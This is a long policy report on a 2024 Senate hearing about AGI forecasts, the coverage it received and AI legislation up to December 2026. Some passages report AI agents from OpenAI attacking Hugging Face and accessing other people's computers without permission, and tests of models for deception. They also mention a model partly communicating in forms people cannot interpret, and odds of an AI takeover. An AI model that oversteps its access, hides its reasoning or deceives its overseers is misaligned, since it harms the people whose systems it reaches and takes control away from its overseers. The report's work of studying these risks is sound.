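After Saunders, Harris and Mitchell had answered, the senator agreed with Harris that the date "isn't that important". He said AI was already doing harm, so Congress needed to act anyway. He wouldn't believe anyone who told him not to worry for five or ten years, he said, because the consequences of getting it wrong were so disastrous. He compared the problem to pandemics, which may come a hundred years apart or only five or ten.

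If pandemics come once a century on average and are equally likely in any year, the chance of at least one is about 5% over the next five years and nearly 10% over the next ten. Preparing at those odds makes sense even though nobody knows the date. The comparison with pandemics is therefore a good argument for preparing for AGI without a date, but it doesn't help in judging how likely AGI is within any particular period, because historians can count past pandemics and AGI has no such record.

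His remark about disbelief is weaker as he put it. The size of a disaster doesn't show when it will happen, so it can't make a forecast of ten years wrong. He probably meant that it is a good reason not to rely entirely on that forecast.

On that reading, his argument holds whenever preparing too early does much less harm than preparing too late, but it is less useful for choosing between measures. Suppose, with invented figures, that a disaster would cost $1 trillion and that a rule would cut its chance by a tenth. If the chance over the next three years is 10%, the rule prevents an expected loss of $10 billion (0.10 × 0.10 × $1 trillion); if it is 1%, the figure is $1 billion. A reporting requirement that costs $200 million is worth it in both cases. A delay to new models that costs $5 billion is worth it only if the chance is 10%, so anyone deciding whether to impose the delay needs a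 forecast.

Blumenthal didn't want to ban AI, though a ban would be justified on even a tiny chance of disaster if any measure against human extinction were worth taking. Minutes earlier he had praised AI's potential for good, especially in medicine. He wanted a standard of safety and effectiveness like the one the Food and Drug Administration applies to new drugs, with what Toner had called a light touch. He accepted that they would not all agree on what a light touch is.

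Acting early also risks writing rules for the wrong technology. The 2023 framework gave GPT-4 as an example of a sophisticated model, and companies passed that level long ago. A law that set its threshold at that level would now cover many ordinary systems, unless Congress had kept updating it.

At the start of the hearing, Blumenthal followed the one-to-three-year forecast with a warning that there was "no time to lose". By the end, he argued that the need to act didn't depend on when AGI arrives. The two positions are compatible, because a short forecast can add urgency to a case for action that doesn't rely on it. The second position is also safer for a politician, because it would still hold if AGI took twenty years.

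### Why did no senator dispute the forecast?

Senators had little opportunity to dispute the forecast. Each had five minutes, a Senate vote interrupted the session, and Blackburn complained of running back and forth between hearings. The witnesses had also worded their claims cautiously. To contradict Saunders's prepared statement, a senator would have had to argue that AGI within three years was implausible. His 10% estimate was easier to question, but he gave it in the closing minutes, and Blumenthal moved on to Harris without asking how he had arrived at it.

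Agreement with the forecast explains Blumenthal's reaction better than anyone else's. Häggström admired how much the senator had learned since a hearing in May 2023. There, Blumenthal had quoted Altman's warning that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman may have been thinking of "the effect on jobs". Blumenthal was still concerned in September 2026, when he sent OpenAI a letter asking when its safety committee had learned of the breaches by its agents. Hawley said he had little to add to Blumenthal's opening statement, but that was a courtesy and hardly shows that he accepted every prediction in it.

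Lack of expertise probably played some part. Kennedy told the witnesses that the American people didn't understand what they were talking about, and "frankly, many times, neither do I". But a senator doesn't need technical knowledge to ask how sure a witness is, or how many colleagues agree. The subject wasn't new to the subcommittee either. At its July 2023 hearing, it had spent "a surprising amount" of time on threats to human existence, according to *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing*. Two months later, Nvidia's chief scientist told the subcommittee that uncontrollable general AI was science fiction. Any senator could have asked Saunders to respond to that remark.

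The best explanation for the senators' silence on the forecast is that they were more interested in present harms. Klobuchar, Blackburn and Blumenthal all mentioned bills they were already working on, about deepfakes, the imitation of performers or children's safety online. The presidential election was seven weeks away. Blumenthal's office had announced the hearing as a chance to explore "guardrails to protect consumers from the harms of AI", so his colleagues had no particular reason to prepare questions about AGI. Their silence is therefore poor evidence of whether they believed the forecast or thought it absurd.

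A sceptic on the panel, such as Gary Marcus, who had testified beside Altman in 2023, might have made the senators examine the forecast. Shortly before the insiders' hearing, Marcus wrote in *Scoop* that Saunders thought AGI within a few years was at least somewhat plausible, but that he himself did not. He fully agreed with Saunders, though, that society could be in serious trouble if it didn't work out how to govern AI before the next big advance, "whenever it may come". This lends some support to Blumenthal's view, because two experts who disagreed about the date both wanted better governance first.

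### How reporters handled the wording

Much of the coverage focused on issues other than AGI. A week before the hearing, Axios' *Former OpenAI, Meta staff to testify on Capitol Hill* (2024) described it as a chance for employees to speak despite strict non-disclosure agreements. On the day of the hearing, The Hill's *Former Google, OpenAI employees testify before Senate on AI regulation* linked it to fears about deepfakes in the coming election. Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Subcommittee Hears Testimony on Risks of AI Management* (2024) led with the need for oversight and quoted Saunders on OpenAI's weak security.

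Later reports were often narrower, and two of them did not mention the forecast. Whistleblower Network News' *Need for Whistleblower Protections in Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2024) is entirely about legal protection for employees. *Former OpenAI, Meta, Google officials urge Congress to adopt AI safety* (2024) covers transparency rules, audits and the pressure on companies to move fast.

TechTarget's *Former OpenAI associates fear AGI, lack of U.S. AI policy* was probably the most careful of the articles that did report the forecast. Its headline is alarming, but it includes the qualifiers "plausible" and "as little as" and mentions the significant gaps that Saunders said remained. It quotes Toner less carefully, joining the beginning of one of her sentences to the end of the next and omitting both of her date ranges. The reporter says instead that many AI companies think they could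 reach AGI "soon", which is much vaguer.

The Decoder quoted Saunders's full sentence beneath its shortened headline. In October, Colson wrote in *Silicon Valley Takes Artificial General Intelligence Seriously—Washington Must Too*, an opinion piece for TIME, that Saunders and some others thought AGI "may be in as little as three years". Colson's wording also omits "plausible", though "may" conveys similar uncertainty.

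Other accounts changed the meaning of Saunders's testimony. The technology site Geeky Gadgets reported that he had revealed that OpenAI was closer to AGI than previously thought. He had made no such comparison, and he had not said which company might build AGI first. The site also reported that current AI systems had shown they could manipulate their supervisors, when he had been warning about future systems. The newsletter Natural 20 announced that an ex-OpenAI employee had "LEAKED DOC TO CONGRESS!", although Saunders had testified in public and the committee had posted his statement online.

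The table compares how five of these accounts handled his two remarks about timing.

| Account | Saunders's three years | His 10% estimate |
|---|---|---|
| TechTarget | "Plausible" and "as little as", with the remaining gaps | Absent |
| The Decoder | "As little as" in the headline, full sentence in the article | Absent |
| Colson | "May be in as little as three years" | Absent |
| Geeky Gadgets | "Within the next three years" | Absent |
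| Häggström | Absent | Quoted in full |

One likely reason for the gap in the last column is that the 10% estimate was not in Saunders's written statement. The Decoder quotes him saying that "the public and the scientific community" must be involved in decisions about risky technology, but Hendrix's transcript of Saunders's speech mentions only the public, so The Decoder's reporter probably copied the quote from the written statement. The estimate's absence from that statement can't fully explain the gap, because the article also reports some of Toner's answers to senators.

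The omission made Saunders sound more confident than he was, because readers also missed his remark that dangerous AI would probably take longer than three years.

### What experts and campaigners took from it

Colson, who runs the AI Policy Institute, made the strongest claim about the hearing's effect. He wrote that policymakers had mostly dismissed AGI as hype or metaphor, and that the session "might have broken through" where earlier discussion had not. As evidence he quoted Blumenthal's remark about one to three years and Hawley's about witnesses without a financial interest in painting a rosy picture. Hawley's remark doesn't mention AGI, so the evidence for a breakthrough is one remark by Blumenthal, who was already concerned. Colson also cited his institute's July 2023 survey, in which most Americans said they expected AGI within five years. The survey may show that voters were open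 to the idea, but it is weak evidence of what Congress thought.

Colson wanted the government to know what the leading companies were building, and the law to require better security against theft. He argued that both would be sensible even if AGI were impossible.

A member of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy attended the hearing and wrote about it in *How to Conduct AI Oversight*. The post lists harm from AGI among four concerns that lawmakers raised, along with election interference, deepfakes and whistleblower protection, but gives no date for it. The attendee mainly concluded that regulation must prioritise third-party testing, done by a body independent of the developer, before and after a model's release. The post also discusses whistleblowers at length, a subject the attendee had worked on before.

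Häggström was most encouraged by how well the witnesses got on. He placed Toner and Saunders in AI safety, which mainly concerns systems powerful enough to rival human control, and Mitchell and Harris in AI ethics, which focuses more on present problems such as bias and disinformation. People in the two fields often accuse each other of working on the wrong problem, but these four agreed on the need for regulation and whistleblower protection, and on the danger of trusting companies to regulate themselves. Häggström still warned readers not to take his good mood as a sign that everything would be all right.

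In online discussions among people who follow AI safety, some commenters talked about China instead of the forecast date. They were impressed that Toner had publicly questioned the argument that regulation would give China the lead. One of them had thought nobody working on AI policy in Washington would do that.

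## What did lawmakers do after the hearing?

By December 2026 Congress had enacted none of the witnesses' main requests. Senators included several of them in bills that had not passed, and California and New York passed weaker versions of others. Few of these measures have a documented link to the hearing, and some began before it. The closest follow-up was on 30 September 2026, when Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, told a Senate subcommittee that he saw about a 50% chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028.

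### What became of each request

All four witnesses wanted legal protection for whistleblowers. Toner and Saunders asked for third-party testing and rules requiring companies to disclose more. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework, which Toner, Saunders and Harris praised, would have added an independent oversight body. Toner also wanted clearer liability rules, more technical staff in government and more public money for research.

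| Request | In Congress by December 2026 | In the states |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower protection | Senate bill in committee since May 2025 | California protects some safety staff |
| Third-party testing | Senate and House bills, none passed | No requirement in California or New York |
| Transparency rules | Bills and drafts, none passed | In force in California, due in New York in January 2027 |
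| Oversight body | Senate talks stalled in September 2026 | New York has provided for an office |
| Clear liability | Several proposals, none passed | General negligence and product-liability law |
| Technical staff and research money | Apparently no dedicated law | California is planning a public computing cluster |

The last request is the hardest to track, because Congress can fund staff or research through any annual spending bill. The US AI Safety Institute, whose testing agreements Padilla had asked about at the hearing, continued after the change of president, and the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025.

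Congress did pass a law on one of the present harms that Mitchell had listed. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including deepfakes, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours. Klobuchar had introduced it with Ted Cruz three months before the hearing. In January 2026, the Senate also passed a bill by Durbin that would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue, according to a legislative tracker from the law firm Steptoe (2026). Senators later agreed on harms like these, which had taken up most of the hearing.

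### From the framework to a testing bill

Blumenthal and Hawley do not appear to have introduced their framework as a single bill. The closest is their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, which they introduced in September 2025. The bill would have the Department of Energy test the most advanced models, meaning those trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Developers would have to take part and give the department the information it requested. A company that deployed a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

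The tests would estimate the risk of "adverse AI incidents". According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), these could include loss of control over a system, a foreign adversary turning it into a weapon, and serious damage to civil liberties or the labour market. The list covers Saunders's worries and some of Harris's.

The bill is weaker than a licence because, as introduced, companies would have to take part in the tests but would not have to pass them, although the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. The bill's threshold could also go out of date, as the framework's reference to GPT-4 did. It counts only the computing power used in training, while models such as o1 also improve when they use more computing power to answer a question.

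In September 2026 the two senators wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote. They argued that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" and that recent attacks by AI agents had removed any doubt about the danger (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled that the House would not act on AI before the November elections. Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. No vote appears to have followed.

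Blumenthal and Hawley led the 2024 hearing, where Saunders asked them for this sort of testing. The hearing may have strengthened their interest, but the idea can't have started there, because their 2023 framework already included testing. By 2026 they were relying on much more recent events.

In July 2026, six House members from both parties proposed a bill that would require developers of the most powerful models to undergo independent security audits, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). The Commerce Department would accredit the auditors. Another bill proposed that week, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let federal authorities halt a model.

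### The whistleblower bill

Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, S. 1792, on 15 May 2025. He had written to OpenAI about its employment agreements in August 2024. The official record of the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) lists Chris Coons, Marsha Blackburn, Amy Klobuchar, Josh Hawley and Brian Schatz as the other sponsors. Blackburn, Klobuchar and Hawley had questioned the witnesses at the 2024 hearing, and Schatz had led the July 2024 letter to Altman.

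The bill would protect people who report an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". The U.S. Senate text defines the first as a lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI technology. The second is a breach of federal law connected with AI, or a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

Saunders's account of the security around GPT-4 fits the first definition almost exactly, but his forecast fits the second much less well. An employee who said there was a 10% chance of catastrophically dangerous AI within three years would be describing a substantial danger, but the company's lawyers could argue that it wasn't specific. The employee would be safer reporting a particular test that the company had skipped.

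According to Legisletter's plain-language summary, *S. 1792*, a worker could take such a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or a manager. Anyone who suffered retaliation could get their job back and double their lost pay. The bill would also stop companies from using contracts to make employees give up these rights. It would not protect someone who went straight to a newspaper, so it offers less than the signers of the 2024 open letter wanted from the companies.

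The prospect of losing money can deter people from speaking out even when nobody fires them. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million of OpenAI equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but the law had offered him little help. The paper also describes a safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the firing had nothing to do with her objections. It is hard for outsiders to determine whether a firing like this was retaliation, which limits what any law against retaliation can do.

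Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues analyzed the bill in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (July 2026) and found that it already met most of what good whistleblower law requires. They wanted Congress to close some gaps, including one that could leave contractors who test frontier models unprotected. This gap matters more if Congress also requires third-party testing, because the testers would then be among the people most likely to see something wrong.

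When Legisletter updated its summary in June 2026, the latest action on the bill was still its referral to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions on the day Grassley introduced it. Grassley chaired the Judiciary Committee, not the health committee, so he could not schedule a vote on the bill there. In 2025 a group of 22 organisations wrote to the health committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, in support of the bill.

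In its statement about their letter, Senator Chuck Grassley's office mentioned the employees who spoke out in June 2024 and Grassley's own letter to OpenAI, but not the September hearing. The bill therefore has a documented connection to the campaign that Saunders joined before he testified. It is less clear whether his testimony also contributed, though half of the bill's sponsors had attended the hearing.

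### State laws and the attempts to override them

California's legislature had passed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, a few weeks before the hearing. For models that cost more than $100 million to train, it would have required developers to write safety plans, be able to shut the model down, hire an independent auditor every year and refrain from retaliating against whistleblowers. Saunders and Kokotajlo had publicly criticised OpenAI in August 2024 for opposing the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, twelve days after Saunders testified. In his veto message, which did not mention the hearing, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security.

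In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the provision.

That September Newsom signed a milder bill, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, issue a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Developers must disclose how far they used outside testers, but they do not have to hire any. After the veto, Newsom had asked experts for advice on frontier AI, and SB 53 drew on their report, so the bill came mainly from work in California rather than from the Senate hearing.

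The new law also protects whistleblowers, but Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The special protections apply to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Saunders, who worked on alignment, might have qualified. An engineer on a product team who noticed that anyone could copy the company's best model probably would not, and would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The federal bill might not help an employee who reported a breach of SB 53 either, since Gitau and colleagues list violations of state AI law among its gaps.

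New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes to it. Large developers will have to publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours, and an office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It does not require independent audits or give AI whistleblowers special protection, though New York's general labour law already covers employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. New York employees may be better off than Californian ones when reporting such dangers.

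In November 2025, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans in Congress were again trying to override state AI laws. They failed to get the measure into that year's defence bill, and in December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court instead.

By 2026 the debate had shifted to a trade in which Congress would set federal safety rules and the states would give up some of theirs. In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The first part of the draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), is about governing frontier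 AI, but one safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. By September Obernolte and Trahan were promoting a comprehensive bill called the Frontier Act.

Senate negotiators were considering a stronger version of the same trade. Rozen (2026) reported in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* that their draft would make companies show they were taking reasonable precautions against harm. The draft would also let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A power to block models is closer to the licensing in the 2023 framework than anything in S. 2938 is. But Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by 29 September and that it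 was unclear whether the senators could introduce a bill before the election.

The length of any override matters more to people who expect AGI soon. If Congress passed a three-year override in early 2027, it would last until 2030, and the states could do little before then if the federal rules proved too weak. Someone who expects AGI in the 2040s could treat those three years as an experiment. Kokotajlo thought there was an even chance that AI companies would automate their own research before the three years ended.

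### Kokotajlo's forecast of September 2026

Toner returned to the Senate in April 2026, but she talked about Chinese companies copying American models. Hawley chaired the hearing most like the one in 2024, which was held by a subcommittee of the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. Earlier that month, Solender and Curi (2026) had reported in *OpenAI faces GOP-led Senate investigation into Hugging Face breach* that Hawley was investigating the attack by OpenAI's agents. Hawley invited Altman to testify, but Altman declined. OpenAI said it had received the invitation only the Friday before.

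Like Saunders, Kokotajlo had left OpenAI in 2024, signed the open letter, and told the senators that he resigned partly because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. His job at OpenAI had included forecasting the future of AI. He now ran the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit.

In his opening talk, published as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), Kokotajlo said that OpenAI and Anthropic were racing to build superintelligence, which he defined as AI better than the best humans at everything, as well as faster and cheaper. They planned to get there by automating AI research. He said AI already wrote almost all the code at such companies, and they were starting to train it to do the rest of the research. His team thought they could succeed "any year now". His own guess was "about 50% chance by end of 2028".

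This is a median date, which none of the 2024 witnesses had given. It is also a date for automating AI research, which is only one line of work, so companies could do it before they reach AGI in OpenAI's sense. Kokotajlo clearly expected this automation to lead to AGI, but he gave the senators no separate date for AGI.

The end of 2028 is also about 15 months after Saunders's three-year period ends. Kokotajlo did not give a probability of success by September 2027. If the chance of success in any given month stayed constant from the day he spoke, 50% by the end of 2028 would imply about 26% by 17 September 2027. If that monthly chance doubled every year, it would imply about 16%. These estimates are not Kokotajlo's, but both are compatible with Saunders's view that a very advanced system could plausibly be built within three years but would probably take longer.

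The two men's agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since they came from the same company and took part in the same campaign. They had some support from outside OpenAI. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, said leading companies could have fully automated AI researchers within two years. Hobbhahn's "could", like Saunders's "plausible", doesn't specify a probability.

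The first of Kokotajlo's two requests was for much more openness. He complained that OpenAI had let METR investigate only one of several incidents and had given it only six days on the premises. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Kokotajlo wanted companies to be required to disclose their incident logs, how they divide computing power between research on new abilities and on safety, and information that would help people predict future progress. These disclosures would let lawmakers test AGI forecasts. In 2024 lawmakers had none of this information and had to rely on what Toner and Saunders had heard from colleagues.

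He also wanted the government to make companies use less of their computing power for AI research. By recent estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic each used about half of theirs for it, and he suggested a limit of 10%. This fivefold cut would probably not make research five times slower, because researchers would drop their least useful experiments first. The effect would also fade as companies added computing power. If a company's total doubled every year, for example, 10% of it would equal half of the original total after about 2.3 years. The delay would be valuable only if somebody used it to make the systems safer.

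Hobbhahn preferred "embedded evaluations", in which independent researchers get the same access as employees and test a model throughout its development. These would go well beyond the testing before and after release that people had discussed in 2024, and would also cover models that a company uses only internally. He also wanted companies to keep their models' reasoning readable. When Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked how far away AI was from communicating in a form people couldn't interpret, Hobbhahn replied "minus 12 months". Researchers had already seen one OpenAI model partly do this the year before.

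The other three witnesses were METR president Chris Painter, who described the attack on Hugging Face; Kurt Gaudette of the security company Dragos, who spoke about threats to utilities; and Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm.

### How the senators responded

Hawley was most interested in who should pay for damage caused by AI. He compared AI agents to any other product and said that "if you break it, you pay for it". The day before, he had announced a bill he was planning with Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat. It would make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, and would make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to both. LaCasse reports that Hawley was unsure AI would cause human extinction.

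Ohm suggested strict liability when an AI system causes death, serious injury or damage to critical infrastructure. The victim would only have to show that the system caused the harm. Under a recklessness rule, the victim would have to show that the company disregarded a serious risk that it knew about or that was obvious, which is hard when nobody fully understands how the system works. Ohm also pointed out that hacking laws usually require proof of intent, which is a problem if a system hacks something without any human having decided to.

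A court may settle part of the question under existing law before Congress passes a new one. On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California over the Hugging Face attack, asking the court to bar its agents from accessing other people's computers without permission. OpenAI called the suit completely without merit. Democrats also kept adding proposals. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House draft that would make it easier to sue AI developers, and a plan for catastrophic risks from the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee.

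In 2026 several senators came close to arguing that America should avoid strict rules so that it could beat China, which nobody had argued at the 2024 hearing. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said that China would not pause if the United States did, and Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, repeatedly said that the country had to stay competitive. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, felt caught "between a rock and a hard place". Gallego was sceptical and asked why China's government, which tightly controls the internet and social media, would let rogue AI agents do as they liked. Toner had made much the same point to Hawley two years earlier.

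Senators could not tell from Kokotajlo's 50% estimate whether losing control of AI or falling behind China was the greater danger, and their replies seem to have depended more on their views of China than on the predicted date.

Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, thought there was a growing understanding that voluntary commitments would not be enough. The day before, AI executives had signed a voluntary commitment at the White House, and Trump called it "morally binding". Blumenthal asked for support for S. 2938 at the hearing. Kokotajlo did not mention the 2024 hearing in his published talk, and the attack on Hugging Face is a much more obvious reason for the session.

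### Other proposals, and what happens to the bills

Earlier in September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI. Sanders called for the ban in response to the Hugging Face attack, and none of the four witnesses in 2024 had asked for one. Irwin (2026) predicted in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* that recent AI bills like this one were "not going anywhere", because few working weeks remained and members were busy with elections, the budget and the war in Iran. She was right about the bills, though Hawley held his hearing sooner than she had expected.

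The New York City Council also heard from former insiders while considering a package of AI bills from its Speaker, Julie Menin. Kokotajlo testified under subpoena on 5 October 2026. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, told the council that on the current path humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly one in three, according to *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026).

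These probabilities of disaster give no timeline. Coxon's description of his own job is more useful for judging how soon AGI could arrive. He said that by the end of his time at Anthropic he was trying to "automate" himself, and that AI was nearly able to do it. The senators did not get this kind of evidence about work inside a company in 2024, although it is still one person's account of one job.

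Any bills that Congress has not passed, including the whistleblower bill and S. 2938, will lapse when its term ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats are set to hold both chambers, and *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) says this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. Trump could still veto whatever they passed. Saunders's three years will run out about eight months into the new Congress.

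## How does the three-year forecast stand in December 2026?

By early December 2026 nobody had shown that they had built AGI by OpenAI's definition, which Saunders used. AI agents could do some tasks that take a skilled person a working week, but they still failed too often to replace most workers. However, Saunders also estimated at least a 10% chance of AI that "could be catastrophically dangerous", and in September 2026 OpenAI released a model that it rated one grade above the high-risk models he had described to the senators.

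### The deadlines

The three-year period that began with the hearing ends on 17 September 2027. By 5 December 2026, 809 of its 1,095 days had passed, or about 74%. If Saunders was recalling an estimate from before he resigned, as his past tense suggests, his three-year period for dangerous AI ends by February 2027, and more than 90% of it had already passed.

The early end of Toner's one-to-three-year range, September 2025, passed without AGI, though the insiders she described had said only that it could be that close.

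### How long can AI work alone?

Saunders took "highly autonomous" to mean that a system could act on its own over long periods. METR, the research group that found no clear advance in o1's autonomy, tracks something similar. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives each model a 50% time horizon, the length of task it should complete half the time, and a shorter 80% horizon.

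In early 2025 the best models had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes. A year later Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had one of about 12 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). That estimate was very uncertain, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR was running out of tasks hard enough to separate the best models. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented results from a new set that included much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

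That is fast even to people who follow AI closely. In January 2026, Cotra guessed that the best horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with only about a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months from Astra's release, it would grow about tenfold in a year, to some ten working weeks by September 2027.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than any single estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's earlier data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so the true value behind a 40-hour estimate could be anywhere between 17 and 92 hours.

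Longer tasks aren't always harder for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty barely rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rose fairly steadily with length. Some of the rapid growth in time horizons before 2025 may therefore have been easier to achieve than it looked, but this doesn't account for the growth from 50 minutes to a week.

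A more serious problem is that METR's original tasks mostly had answers that a computer could check. The new set includes some that call for judgement. One asked models to design AI evaluations for METR's own researchers, who judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving at such work. METR put Anthropic's Opus 5.5 at "borderline above the bar" on the design task, Faisal reports, whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. But there were too few judgement tasks to show how quickly the gap is closing.

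*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that the company's agents, when given internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, completed 46% of them without help in October, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed about 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. OpenAI said that humans were still central to AI development.

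An agent that succeeds at 46% of such tasks is useful to a researcher who can check its work and discard the failures, but it is much less useful alone. If a day's work consisted of three such tasks in a row, and each succeeded independently, the agent would complete all three about 10% of the time (0.46³ ≈ 0.097). That estimate is too low because real agents can sometimes notice a mistake and go back, but failing more than half of all half-day tasks would still be unacceptable for a human employee.

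OpenAI's figure also implies a 50% horizon of a few hours on its own research, less than a tenth of METR's working week. The gap is wider at 80% reliability. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared company data with estimates derived from METR's chart and found the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's real horizon and 41 times Google's. According to Faisal, Naam put the real horizons at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google.

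These comparisons are rough. Researchers may give agents tasks that are vague or impossible, and Anthropic, which has released less data, may be ahead of both companies. Still, OpenAI's numbers, unlike METR's chart, suggest that task length isn't the main reason its agents fail. They fail about a fifth of tasks that take a person 15 minutes, yet complete nearly half of those that take ten times as long. They seem to fail for reasons that can arise in a task of any length, such as a misunderstood request or missing background.

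AI has become much more autonomous since Toner called its results "pretty basic" at the hearing. It can do long stretches of well-defined work alone, but few OpenAI researchers could yet hand it a week of ordinary work and expect it to be done.

### Can AI do most paid work?

The other half of OpenAI's definition is that AGI must outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Two tests from 2025 gave very different results depending on what they counted as work. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) used tasks from 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the American economy. Professionals compared the models' work with that of human experts without knowing which was which, and they rated the best model at the time as equal to or better than the expert nearly half the time. A month later, the *Remote Labor Index* (2025), from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, tested agents on whole freelance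 projects, such as making an animation or an architectural plan. The best agent finished 2.5% of them to a standard a client would accept.

A *GDPval* task came with clear instructions and the necessary files, and usually called for a single document. A freelance project can involve dozens of steps and several kinds of software, and one bad step can ruin the result. Both sets of scores are more than a year old and far below what models could do by late 2026, but there is still a difference between doing a task and doing a job.

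In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, the research group where she works. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two models at the top of its general index of AI capabilities. Epoch is one small employer, and its standards may be high, but its employees do computer-based research, which should suit these models better than most occupations do.

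OpenAI's launch announcement for the first GPT-6 Astra, in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, contains a mixture of large and small gains:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench, a test of professional work | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| OpenAI's internal data science tasks | 30.5% | 40.9% |
| OpenAI's internal design tasks | 47.4% | 50.0% |
| HealthBench Professional, on medical questions | 60.5% | 63.4% |

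A score of 50% on a test doesn't mean that a model can do half of an occupation, and the company chose which tests to publish. The uneven gains are more informative. The new model more than doubled its predecessor's score on the first test, but the score on the medical test barely changed.

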